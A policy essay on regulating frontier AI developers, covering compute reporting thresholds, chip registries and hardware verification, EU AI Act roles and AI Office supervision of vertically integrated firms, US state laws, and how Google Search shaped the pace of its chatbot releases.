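The hardware threshold has also become outdated quickly. At the end of 2023, two months after the order, OpenAI's entire capacity was equivalent to about 103,000 H100s, almost exactly one reportable cluster. Two years later, it was equivalent to seventeen such clusters. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a tenth of the later capacity could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 17 days.

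### Chips that nobody sells

Nvidia's public statements about its sales help outsiders estimate who owns its chips. Epoch AI bases its estimates of the largest chip fleets on Nvidia's disclosure that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data center revenue. It then uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the buyers, and checks the result against each buyer's capital spending. The method is rough, but its starting figure comes from a company that must report its revenue accurately to investors.

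The TPUs Google keeps for its own use generate no customer invoices or reported sales revenue. Epoch AI's ownership data goes back to 2022 but covers TPUs only from 2023. Amazon's Trainium chips raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

The companies that help Google produce TPUs have records of what they delivered, so the gap is smaller than it first appears. Sastry and colleagues include an international registry of AI chips among their proposals. The registry would cover the TPUs that Google keeps if it recorded chips when they left the factory, but not if it recorded only sales to the final user. Recording chips at the factory would need Taiwan's cooperation.

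A registry would still only count chips, and Google's use of them is harder to check because it trains models on its own hardware. Under the 2023 order, if Anthropic had trained a model above the threshold on Amazon's hardware, Anthropic would have reported the run and Amazon would have reported the cluster. An official could have compared the two reports and asked about any mismatch. For a Gemini model, Google would have filed both reports, so the official would not have had a second company's report to compare.

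The order applied to anyone who built or possessed a large cluster, whether or not they had bought the chips, so integrated firms like Google had the same duty to report as anyone else. But the government had no second company's records to check Google's answers against. A permanent rule would have had the same weakness unless it also provided for inspections.

For a regulator, then, concentration helps most with finding the hardware. Integration makes it harder to find out how a company uses that hardware.

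### Frontier models below the threshold

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a different problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high.

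If so, several of the world's most capable models would not have triggered the 2023 order's reporting duty for models. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, a clarification on X confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the shortfall does not come from leaving out the later stages of training.

The post called this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Its example was Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a dangerous model needs less compute each year, the much more numerous smaller clusters become dangerous too. One reply argued that secret projects would be easier than assumed in the plan, so a pause could not last as long.

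Another reply, by the user Vladimir_Nesov, pointed out that Kaplan had written about *most* Claude models, so the strongest may have used more compute. Nesov supposed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If methods developed since then are three times as efficient, a developer would now need about 10<sup>26</sup> to match it, and more to match its successors. These numbers are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to match an old model, while the leaders can use the same algorithms with more compute to build something stronger. A fixed threshold can therefore still catch the largest training runs but miss models that would have seemed alarming a year earlier.

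Kaplan also described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because a lab uses much of its compute on experiments. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A threshold for a single run leaves out the compute used to develop the better algorithm. A regulator could instead set a threshold for a company's total research compute, but would then need to know how the company divides its chips between research and other uses, which is the figure outsiders find hardest to estimate for Google and Meta.

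A model can also improve after training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position* how developers and users get more from a finished model by giving it more computing time for each answer or connecting it to tools. Training compute would not have predicted the results in two of their examples. A method that combines many attempts at a problem brought a small open model, Qwen3-4B, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes.

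Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, which would be subject to many of the rules they discuss. The paper proposes keeping rules for models and adding rules for the companies that provide them, the systems and agents that use them, and the clouds they run on. Google is active in all of these areas, so the proposal would not obviously lighten its obligations.

### Other ways to decide who is covered

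The simplest response to better algorithms is to lower the threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations that would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, this would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

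David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November that a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would favor the richest labs by burdening smaller developers. According to EconoTimes, he said the threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10<sup>27</sup> operations associated with leading models. Kaplan's statement four days later weakened that comparison by showing that many leading Claude models were within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold.

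The concern about small developers is reasonable for a rule based on compute alone. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s can perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 29 days, and far more organizations can afford 10,000 chips than 100,000. Anthropic's version exempts most small developers through its size test. But the exemption also covers a lab with little revenue and a modest budget that trains a dangerous model efficiently, and better algorithms make such labs more likely.

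Some proposals rely more on financial criteria. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a Michigan bill has no compute threshold and would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists company valuation, capital raised, revenue, research spending and number of AI staff alongside 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also includes a requirement about what the company's systems can do.

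Spending is easy to measure at a specialized lab because the lab pays other companies for its chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. When Google trains a model on its own TPUs, the cost depends on how its accountants price chips the company already owns. They could use the cost of making the chip, the cost of its electricity, or the price a cloud customer would have paid. The choice matters much more for a limit of $5 million per model than for a threshold of $1 billion a year, which Google passes by any method.

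A capability threshold targets the danger more directly. The law could apply to any model that passes a test of, say, skill in cyberattacks, regardless of how its developer trained it. Anthropic suggests that such a threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. The drawback is that a company can test a model only after at least part of the training is complete, whereas it knows before the run starts how many chips it has set aside. By the time of the test, someone could steal the weights. The result also depends on the testers' skill and on tools that users may invent after release.

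Labs have proposed another measure, pretraining loss, which they can track during training. It scores how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and it falls as the model improves. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each lab would commit not to pass a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but pointed out that the measure does not cover reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their skill at science and coding. Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms. But outsiders cannot estimate it from chip purchases or electricity bills, so they would have to trust the lab or send someone inside.

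Whichever measure a legislature chooses, someone needs the power to change it. The Biden order gave that power to the Commerce Department. California's legislators removed the attorney general's power to use regulations to change which developers SB 53 covers, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. They also excluded models below the compute threshold. A number fixed by statute gives companies certainty, but the state would need a new law to update it after a year in which algorithms improved as fast as they did in 2026.

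### Inspecting sites and chips

Where no second company is involved, inspectors could take its place. In November 2026, California published recommendations that would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Governor Newsom had recently signed a law creating a framework for independent verification organizations, but the wider powers would need further action.

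Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company allocates its compute and describes a voluntary plan to have evaluators from several outside organizations check them. The evaluators would have access to systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams. Similar access at Google would resolve much of the uncertainty about how it divides its TPUs. But a company can withdraw voluntary access, so a regulator could rely on outside evaluators only if the law guaranteed their access.

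In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme in which each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights it was processing, and the developer would keep a full record of its training runs. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the fingerprints matched the declared runs. A modest sample would probably be enough to detect a large undeclared run, because such a run would leave traces on many chips. The scheme requires a complete list of chips, though, since a developer could train secretly on any that were missing.

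Sastry and colleagues discuss stronger measures. Manufacturers could limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would make it impractical to combine them for a very large training run. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless a license is renewed, which would allow them to be disabled remotely. Or a large run might need digital approval from several parties, such as the developer and a regulator, so that someone outside the company could block it. Sastry and colleagues caution that proposals for governing compute vary greatly in readiness, with some already in pilots and others waiting for fundamental research. The hardware measures would not restrain the millions of chips already in use unless their owners could add the controls later.

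Because Google is vertically integrated, it could install a monitoring system across its TPUs without negotiating with a chip supplier or persuading cloud companies to buy a restricted product. But it would also be designing the system that monitored it, so independent engineers would have to examine the design, then test chips from the factory to confirm that they matched it. With Nvidia's chips, the company that builds the monitor is usually not the one training the model, although Nvidia would not want to displease its largest customers.

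## Who owes which legal duty when one firm does everything

An inspector who finds a dangerous product or an undeclared training run needs to know which company is responsible. AI laws usually assign duties by role, such as training a model or selling a product that uses one, and an integrated firm has several of these roles at once. The European Union's AI Act defines the roles in the most detail, and a 2026 amendment changed who supervises a company that has more than one.

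### Roles in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model, such as GPT or Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks and be part of many products. An AI system is a working product, such as a chatbot that runs on one of these models.

A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work, as a bank does when it gives its staff a chatbot. A downstream provider builds a model into a system. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this definition covers both models from another company and models that are "vertically integrated." Google is therefore a model provider when it releases Gemini and a downstream provider when it builds Gemini into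 its search engine.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation for regulators, tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce the risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents.

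A company can't avoid these duties by keeping a model for its own products. Under *Recital 97*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as being on the market once its provider sells a system that contains it, and the duties for models then apply alongside those for systems. Purely internal uses that don't affect anyone's rights are exempt, unless the model is among the most capable.

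A company can also become a provider by changing someone else's model, but only if the change is large enough, according to the law firm CMS's guide *General-purpose AI models*. The European Commission (2025) suggested a threshold based on the compute used for the change, set at one third of the compute that went into the original model. Cursor's maker, which adapted Kimi K2.5, might be above or below that threshold.

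The Act exempts research, testing and development before release, so most of its duties begin when a product reaches the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold, but it does not need permission to train the model.

### Who supervises an integrated firm

National authorities supervise most AI systems in the EU. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Before the amendment, the office could also supervise a system if one provider had developed both the system and its model. The old wording, preserved in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*, gave it these powers without making it the only supervisor.

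The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, and also postponed the rules for high-risk systems and banned "nudification" apps. The EU's published text makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" where the model and the system come from the same provider, or from providers within the same undertaking. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws, the office's new powers applied from August 2.

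The Council of the EU (2026) listed the division of powers as one of five political topics for negotiations with the European Parliament on April 28. Mondaq, a legal news site, reported that Parliament wanted the rule to cover providers in the same "group of undertakings," while the Council preferred the "same undertaking." The Council's wording prevailed. In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can contain several legal entities, and a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary normally count as one. Google in California and its DeepMind subsidiary in London would therefore almost certainly be a single undertaking.

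A company can change which authority supervises its AI product by changing the model underneath. Suppose Microsoft offers an assistant that runs on an OpenAI model. Microsoft owns only a minority of OpenAI, so the two are probably separate undertakings, and national authorities would supervise the assistant. If Microsoft replaced the OpenAI model with one of its own MAI models, the AI Office would supervise it instead, even if users noticed no difference.

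National authorities remain responsible for some systems even when one company makes everything. These include systems that help run critical infrastructure, certain systems used in courts, and systems related to products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. They also include some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

A second rule covers AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act. The AI Office has exclusive authority over the provider of such a system, whoever made the model. If Microsoft put its assistant into Bing, which the Commission has designated, the office would supervise Microsoft whichever model the assistant used.

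For these systems, the office starts with the risk assessments, protective measures and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. It can investigate violations of the AI Act afterwards, but officials may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If it refuses, the Commission could learn about a fault while examining a search engine and still have to request the same evidence again under the AI Act.

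The AI Office's exclusive authority covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. A hospital that uses Google's assistant remains under national supervision, while Google answers to the office. If a national authority suspects Google of a violation, it can send the office a reasoned request. The office then has up to four months to confirm that it will act or explain why it won't.

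This arrangement helps a regulator understand an integrated firm, because the same office can trace a fault from the model to the product. But if the office is short of staff or under political pressure, no national authority can act against the provider in its place. The amendment requires the EU to give the office adequate resources but does not specify a number of staff.

### One product from five companies

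Suppose a chip designer sells accelerators to a cloud provider, which rents them to a lab. The lab trains a model and licenses it to a company that builds an assistant. A search company adds the assistant to its very large search engine under its own brand. The table compares this arrangement with a single firm that does all five jobs.

| Step | Main duties in the EU | What passes between five companies | What changes inside one firm |
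|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | None for designing them | Sales contract, invoices, delivery records | No sale; the firm's accounts record the cost |
| Cloud | None for renting out compute alone | Lease, bills, usage records | Managers allocate the chips |
| Model | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary; for the most capable models, testing, security and incident reports | License; information about abilities and limits | Duties to regulators remain; product staff get information from colleagues |
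| Assistant | Telling people they are dealing with AI; marking generated content | Contract, test results, fault reports | Duties to users remain; test results and fault reports stay inside |
| Search | The assistant's duties under the search company's brand; yearly risk assessment and independent audit | Audit report, which becomes public | No change |

When five companies share the chain, the AI Office supervises the lab's model and the assistant in the search engine, while national authorities supervise the assistant that its maker sells separately. When one firm runs the whole chain, the AI Office supervises everything in it that the Act covers.

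Suppose the lab's testers find that the model sometimes gives the wrong dose of a medicine. The lab has to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand the model's limits. The assistant's maker could then block medical questions, ask the lab to fix the model or switch to another one. Even if it did nothing, it would have a dated record of what the lab had told it.

In the integrated firm, the testers would tell the people building the assistant. The firm is its own downstream provider, so it should still write the information down. But the only recipients work for the same company, and a manager who wants to launch on time may have authority over both groups. A regulator or a court could obtain the messages later if the firm kept them and someone knew to ask for them.

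Many integrated firms also sell their models to outsiders, which makes some of this information available outside the firm. Google has to describe Gemini's limits to companies that build on it through Google Cloud, so an outside customer may learn about the same fault. This protection is weaker when Google uses a newer or modified model in its own search engine.

The Act's clearest requirement for a written agreement between companies applies to high-risk systems. Suppose the search company turns the assistant into a tool that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Under the Act's value chain rules, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, the search company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the product's purpose. The assistant's original maker must then supply documentation, describe known failures and allow targeted access for testing.

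The original maker can avoid these duties with a sentence in its terms that clearly rules out high-risk uses in advance, even if a customer then goes ahead with a high-risk product. The customer would be breaking those terms, but that would do little to help an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected.

The ranking tool's provider also needs written agreements with its suppliers on the information, access and help they will give it. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels research organization CERRE, explains that this duty covers companies that supply inputs, and notes that real value chains are often more complex than the Act's roles. A cloud provider could be covered if its services form part of the high-risk system. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of inputs and allowed fines for companies that ignore these duties. The duties apply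 to hiring tools from December 2027.

An integrated firm has no obvious third party to sign such an agreement with for its own model. Its subsidiaries might sign one with each other, but the same parent would control both sides.

### What regulators can ask for instead

The AI Office could use its powers to replace some of these records. It can order a company to explain its systems, give access to them and keep relevant data. It can bring in outside experts, enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. But its right of entry does not cover data centers in the United States, where most American labs train their models.

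When the Commission evaluates a general-purpose model, separate European Union rules let it request as much access as the provider's employees have. It can also require the provider to turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Officials could therefore learn more about a model than a customer would through a contract.

Customers test a product before buying it and complain when it fails, without anyone having to order an inspection. The AI Office, by contrast, has to choose which of many products to spend time on.

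An integrated firm can face a larger fine. For most violations, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Alphabet had more than $400 billion in revenue in 2025, so its limit would be about $12 billion. An independent assistant company with €100 million in revenue would face at most €15 million for the same violation. The office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily revenue on a company that refuses to cooperate.

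### Coverage of the three state laws

American state laws take a simpler approach. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 put their main duties on the developer of a frontier model and do not divide responsibility along a supply chain.

| Law | In effect | Main group covered | Distinctive duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
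| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Independent audit every year from 2028 |

SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue along with the developer's own when determining whether the developer is large enough to owe the full set of duties. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. A lab with $100 million in revenue would be too small by itself to owe the full set, but would owe it the year after Google bought the lab. New York adopted the same approach when it amended its law to match California's. Illinois also regulates "large frontier developers," which suggests it counts revenue the same way.

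This test works well for full ownership but can miss looser ties. If Nvidia bought a fifth of a young lab and supplied all its chips, it could have a lot of influence over the lab without controlling it, so Nvidia's revenue would not count. The lab would still have some duties in California, where even smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about new models and report critical incidents.

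None of the three laws gives a company duties just because it designs chips or runs data centers. An affiliate's revenue can make the developer large enough to be covered, but the affiliate itself does not have to report anything. If Anthropic trains a model on Amazon's hardware, Amazon's role does not require a separate report. Google likewise has one set of duties for Gemini, as its developer. These laws require companies to pass very little to each other, so they affect such exchanges less than the EU's rules do.

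California requires large developers to regularly send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A firm that uses a powerful model to run its data centers before selling it to anyone may therefore have to report to the state before most of its EU duties begin.

The fines are small for a company of Google's size. California caps them at $1 million per violation, and New York sets the same cap for a first violation. Illinois's yearly audit may matter more, because it brings in an outsider whether or not the firm has customers who ask questions.

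### The cluster rules in SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would also have put duties on the operators of large computing clusters. When a customer rented enough compute to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, record how it was paying, and assess whether it planned to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years, give them to the attorney general on request, and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was training or running on the cluster.

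These duties resemble the record-keeping and enforcement roles that Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud providers. The duties would have applied to American customers, whom the January 2024 federal proposal left out. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it focused on the size and cost of models rather than on how people used them. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, contains no duties for cluster operators.

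SB 1047's rules for computing clusters would have applied only when a cluster's operator had a customer. Google has no customer when it trains Gemini in its own data centers, so the rules probably would not have required anything of its data center staff. Google would still have had to meet the bill's separate duties for developers, including being able to shut down its own model.

### The case for one accountable firm

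Before the AI Act's text was final, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that when several companies produce a system together, each may control only part of what causes a harm. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see along the supply chain. A company may know its direct suppliers and customers but little about anyone beyond them.

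For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, academia and open-source projects. Many thought the questions in ethics guidelines were outside their responsibility or their power to address. They often left such work to whoever came before or after them in the chain. In Marketplace's *Regulating the tangled AI supply chain* (2026), Widder compared this attitude with Nike's response to child labor at its contractors. In his paraphrase, the company had told its contractor not to do it and considered that enough.

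*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes how divided control also makes repairs harder. A company that builds on someone else's model may be unable to restore its product's earlier behavior after the model changes, whatever it does to its own part. If one organization controls everything, its teams can fix the problem together without negotiating for information.

Their experiments also found that explanations of an AI decision became less faithful as the chain of models grew longer and wider. Integration would not necessarily fix this, because the loss comes from combining models, and a single firm can combine many models too. But its engineers could at least examine each one.

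A person harmed by wrong medical advice has an easier claim against a single firm, because the lab can't blame the assistant's maker and the search company can't claim that it relied on a supplier. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, reduces this advantage because it covers software and lets an injured person claim full compensation from any one of several companies liable for the same damage. The person still has to work out what went wrong, but no longer has to divide the blame among the companies before being paid.

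Widder and Nafus's findings also give a reason to doubt that integration makes people take responsibility. Large companies divide work among teams that use one another's components, and an engineer can assume that another department will deal with a danger just as easily as they could assume that another company would. Google can be legally responsible for every part of a product even if no employee feels responsible for the whole.

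### The case for several companies

Companies that contract with each other create evidence before anything goes wrong. A buyer wants to know about faults because it may have to repay its own customers, and a supplier wants proof that it gave a warning, so each has a reason to keep records that the other might not want kept. In the example of the wrong doses, the assistant's maker could also refuse to launch, which would cost the lab money.

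Companies in the AI supply chain do not always have these opposing interests. Widder said in the Marketplace interview that they are allies on some matters and competitors on others. They all benefit when more people use AI. Microsoft and OpenAI both stood to gain from testing GPT-4 early in India, and their shared safety board did not stop the test. A supplier with much more bargaining power can also impose terms that limit what it discloses and disclaim much of its responsibility, and confidentiality clauses may keep a warning from reaching the public.

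The benefits of separate companies depend on what the law requires them to tell each other and on whether the buyer is able to refuse the deal. A single firm is mostly beneficial after an accident, when a court or regulator needs someone to hold responsible. For severe risks, a warning before release is more useful than a clear defendant afterwards, which favors separate companies if they actually warn each other.

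A legislature could require some of those warnings from an integrated firm without breaking it up. The AI Act already treats such a firm as a downstream provider of its own model. The EU could require the model's developers to give the product staff the same written information an outside customer would get, and to send the AI Office a copy before launch. The product staff still couldn't switch suppliers as a customer could, but the AI Office would have the warning in time to act on it.

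## Google Search as a reason for caution and for speed

A written warning before launch helps only if managers have a reason to act on it. Google has a reason that OpenAI lacked when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, because a faulty chatbot could lose Google the trust of the billions of people who use its search engine. Search advertising brought in about $162 billion that year, more than half of Google's revenue. But Search also gives Google a reason to hurry, because a rival's chatbot could take those users away.

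### Two effects of already having a profitable product

Economists have studied this conflict for decades. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between what a company earns if it invests in a new product and what it earns if it doesn't. That difference can be small for a company already making money.

Suppose an established company earns p<sub>0</sub> from its old product and would earn p<sub>1</sub> after introducing a new one. It gains only p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>, because the new product takes sales from the old one. A newcomer that could win the whole market starts from nothing and gains all of p<sub>1</sub>. Kenneth Arrow described this in 1962, and economists later named it the replacement effect. The Minneapolis Fed explains that Arrow assumed the established company faced no threat of a rival getting the innovation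 first.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. In their version, only one company can have the new product, for example because it holds the patent. If the newcomer gets it, the two companies share the market, with the established company earning d and the newcomer earning e. The established company would pay up to p<sub>1</sub> − d to get the product first, while the newcomer would pay up to e. Two competitors usually earn less in total than a monopolist, so d + e is less than p<sub>1</sub>, and the established company is willing to pay more, which is called the efficiency effect.

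Suppose p<sub>0</sub> is 100, p<sub>1</sub> is 120, d is 60 and e is 40.

- With no threat of entry, the established company gains 120 − 100 = 20, while a newcomer able to take the whole market would gain 120.
- With a newcomer ready to enter, the established company would pay up to 120 − 60 = 60, and the newcomer up to 40.

Google's position changed after ChatGPT because OpenAI already had a chatbot and Google could not buy exclusive rights to the idea. Google now had to compare its profits with and without a chatbot of its own. The table uses assumed values of 95 with one and 60 without.

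It also adds a cost that neither result includes, the damage a bad launch could do to the existing business. A 10 percent chance of losing 250, for example, adds an expected cost of 25.

| Situation | Profit without the new product | Profit with it | Gain | Gain minus expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival can offer the product | 100 | 120 | 20 | −5 |
| Only one company can have it, and a rival is ready to take it | 60 | 120 | 60 | 35 |
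| A rival already offers it | 60 | 95 | 35 | 10 |

The company holds the product back when it has no rival and releases it in the other two situations, even though the product is equally risky in all three. A company can therefore sincerely want to protect its reputation and still drop its caution as soon as a competitor appears.

According to *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect*, Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that, when success in research is uncertain, the efficiency effect (the motive to get in first) can outweigh the replacement effect only if the innovation is not drastic. A drastic innovation leaves the old product unable to compete. In 2022 nobody knew whether chatbots would leave search engines in that position.

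### Holding back LaMDA

Google announced LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. Google let some people try a restricted version in 2022 but did not release a general chatbot. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on the technology, left in 2021 after failing to persuade Google to release it. They founded Character.AI, which lets people talk with invented characters.

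At a staff meeting in December 2022, just after ChatGPT passed one million users, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. According to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2022), Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean answered that Google had similar capabilities but that mistakes would hurt it more, because people have to trust its answers. Dean said Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the reputational risk, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

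Pichai and Dean were explaining a delay that had just become embarrassing, so they had reason to present it as caution. Fear for advertising revenue would have caused the same delay. A chatbot that gives one direct answer leaves less room for ads than a page of links, and it costs more to run. Google's executives probably had both motives.

Whatever the motive, the search business delayed the release of LaMDA much more than it delayed the research. Google had trained a capable conversational model well before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

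### The code red and Bard

Within weeks of the launch of ChatGPT, Google's management declared a "code red." Nolan attributes the declaration to fear for the core search business. In January 2023 the New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in releasing AI. The company also created a fast track for its reviews of whether new technology was fair and ethical. LaMDA had not become safer since the staff meeting, but delaying its release had become a greater risk to Google's business.

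Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. An advertisement for it showed an answer from Bard that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. After Reuters reported the mistake on February 8, Alphabet's shares fell almost 8 percent in a day, reducing the company's value by about $100 billion.

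This seems to confirm what Pichai and Dean had told their staff. A startup's chatbot could make the same mistake and few people would notice. But Microsoft had presented a new version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology the day before, and Google's event on February 8 disappointed many viewers. Investors may have been selling because Google looked slow as well as because Bard was wrong. If so, the share price gave Google's managers reason both to check their advertisements more carefully and to release products sooner.

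Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on March 21, six weeks after the error. Bloomberg reported in April that Jen Gennai, who led the company's AI governance group, had overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior managers, who decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority.

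### AI answers in Search

Google was slower to change Search itself. In May 2023, it began testing AI-written answers with users who signed up for them. A year later, it started showing such answers, called AI Overviews, to everyone in the United States. Some contained absurd advice, such as putting glue in pizza sauce or eating a small rock every day.

Liz Reid, the head of Search, replied that some of the circulating screenshots were fake and that many of the real errors came from unusual questions. Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on using jokes and forum posts as sources, and showed the answers less often for some kinds of questions. It kept the feature and later extended it to more than 100 countries.

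Concern for its reputation did lead Google to suspend one feature for longer. In February 2024 Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google stopped it from making pictures of people, and Pichai told staff the results were "completely unacceptable." Google did not restore the feature until August.

In both cases Google reacted to failures that any user could see and share. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack would not be visible in the same way, so public ridicule is a poor substitute for tests of dangerous capabilities.

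Google did not lose search revenue in these years, although the replacement effect would predict a loss. Its revenue from Search rose to about $198 billion in 2024. As it became clear that AI answers could coexist with advertising, Google had less reason to hold them back.

### A late model card and a first-day release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and made it available to free users a few days later. It did not publish a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, until April 16. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish such reports for all significant new public models.

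Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product team, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental. Doshi said Google had already tested the model's safety, including with testers who tried to make it misbehave, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Outside experts criticized the first version of the card for lacking detail, and Google published a longer report later that month.

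In August 2025, 60 British MPs signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting them. The label "experimental" would be a better excuse if Google had limited the model to a small group of testers, but the public used it for three weeks without the information outsiders needed to judge Google's tests.

Google released Gemini 3 and its model card on November 18, 2025. The same day, it added the model to AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, for paying subscribers in the United States. This was the first time Google had added a new Gemini model to Search on the day of release. Three years earlier, executives had cited Search as a reason to wait, but now Search gave Google an audience that no specialized lab could match.

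Google also put pressure on OpenAI. Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals, and its rapid growth led OpenAI to declare its own code red in late 2025, as Nolan recounts. Google's strength in distribution probably pushed OpenAI, a specialized lab, to move faster, even though Google itself could have survived a slower year.

### Gemini 4 arrives in stages

On September 30, 2026, Google gave its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a small group of cybersecurity partners instead of repeating the first-day release, and it took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Google said it would widen access after more testing.

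Subscribers to Google's paid AI plans could use Gemini 4 Argon in AI Mode from October 13 (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search's AI Mode Gains Gemini 4 Argon*). On November 12, Google brought a different model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, to all Search users worldwide. *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes Google calling it the biggest model upgrade to Search yet. Gemini 4 Neon reached AI Mode on December 3, about two weeks after its announcement, again only for subscribers (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*).

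This is more careful than one might expect given the race with OpenAI. Google may have started with security specialists out of caution about cyberattacks, and it probably limited its strongest models to paying users because of cost. In tests by the independent company Artificial Analysis, Argon cost $1.99 per task even at a 50 percent discount, far too much for ordinary searches.

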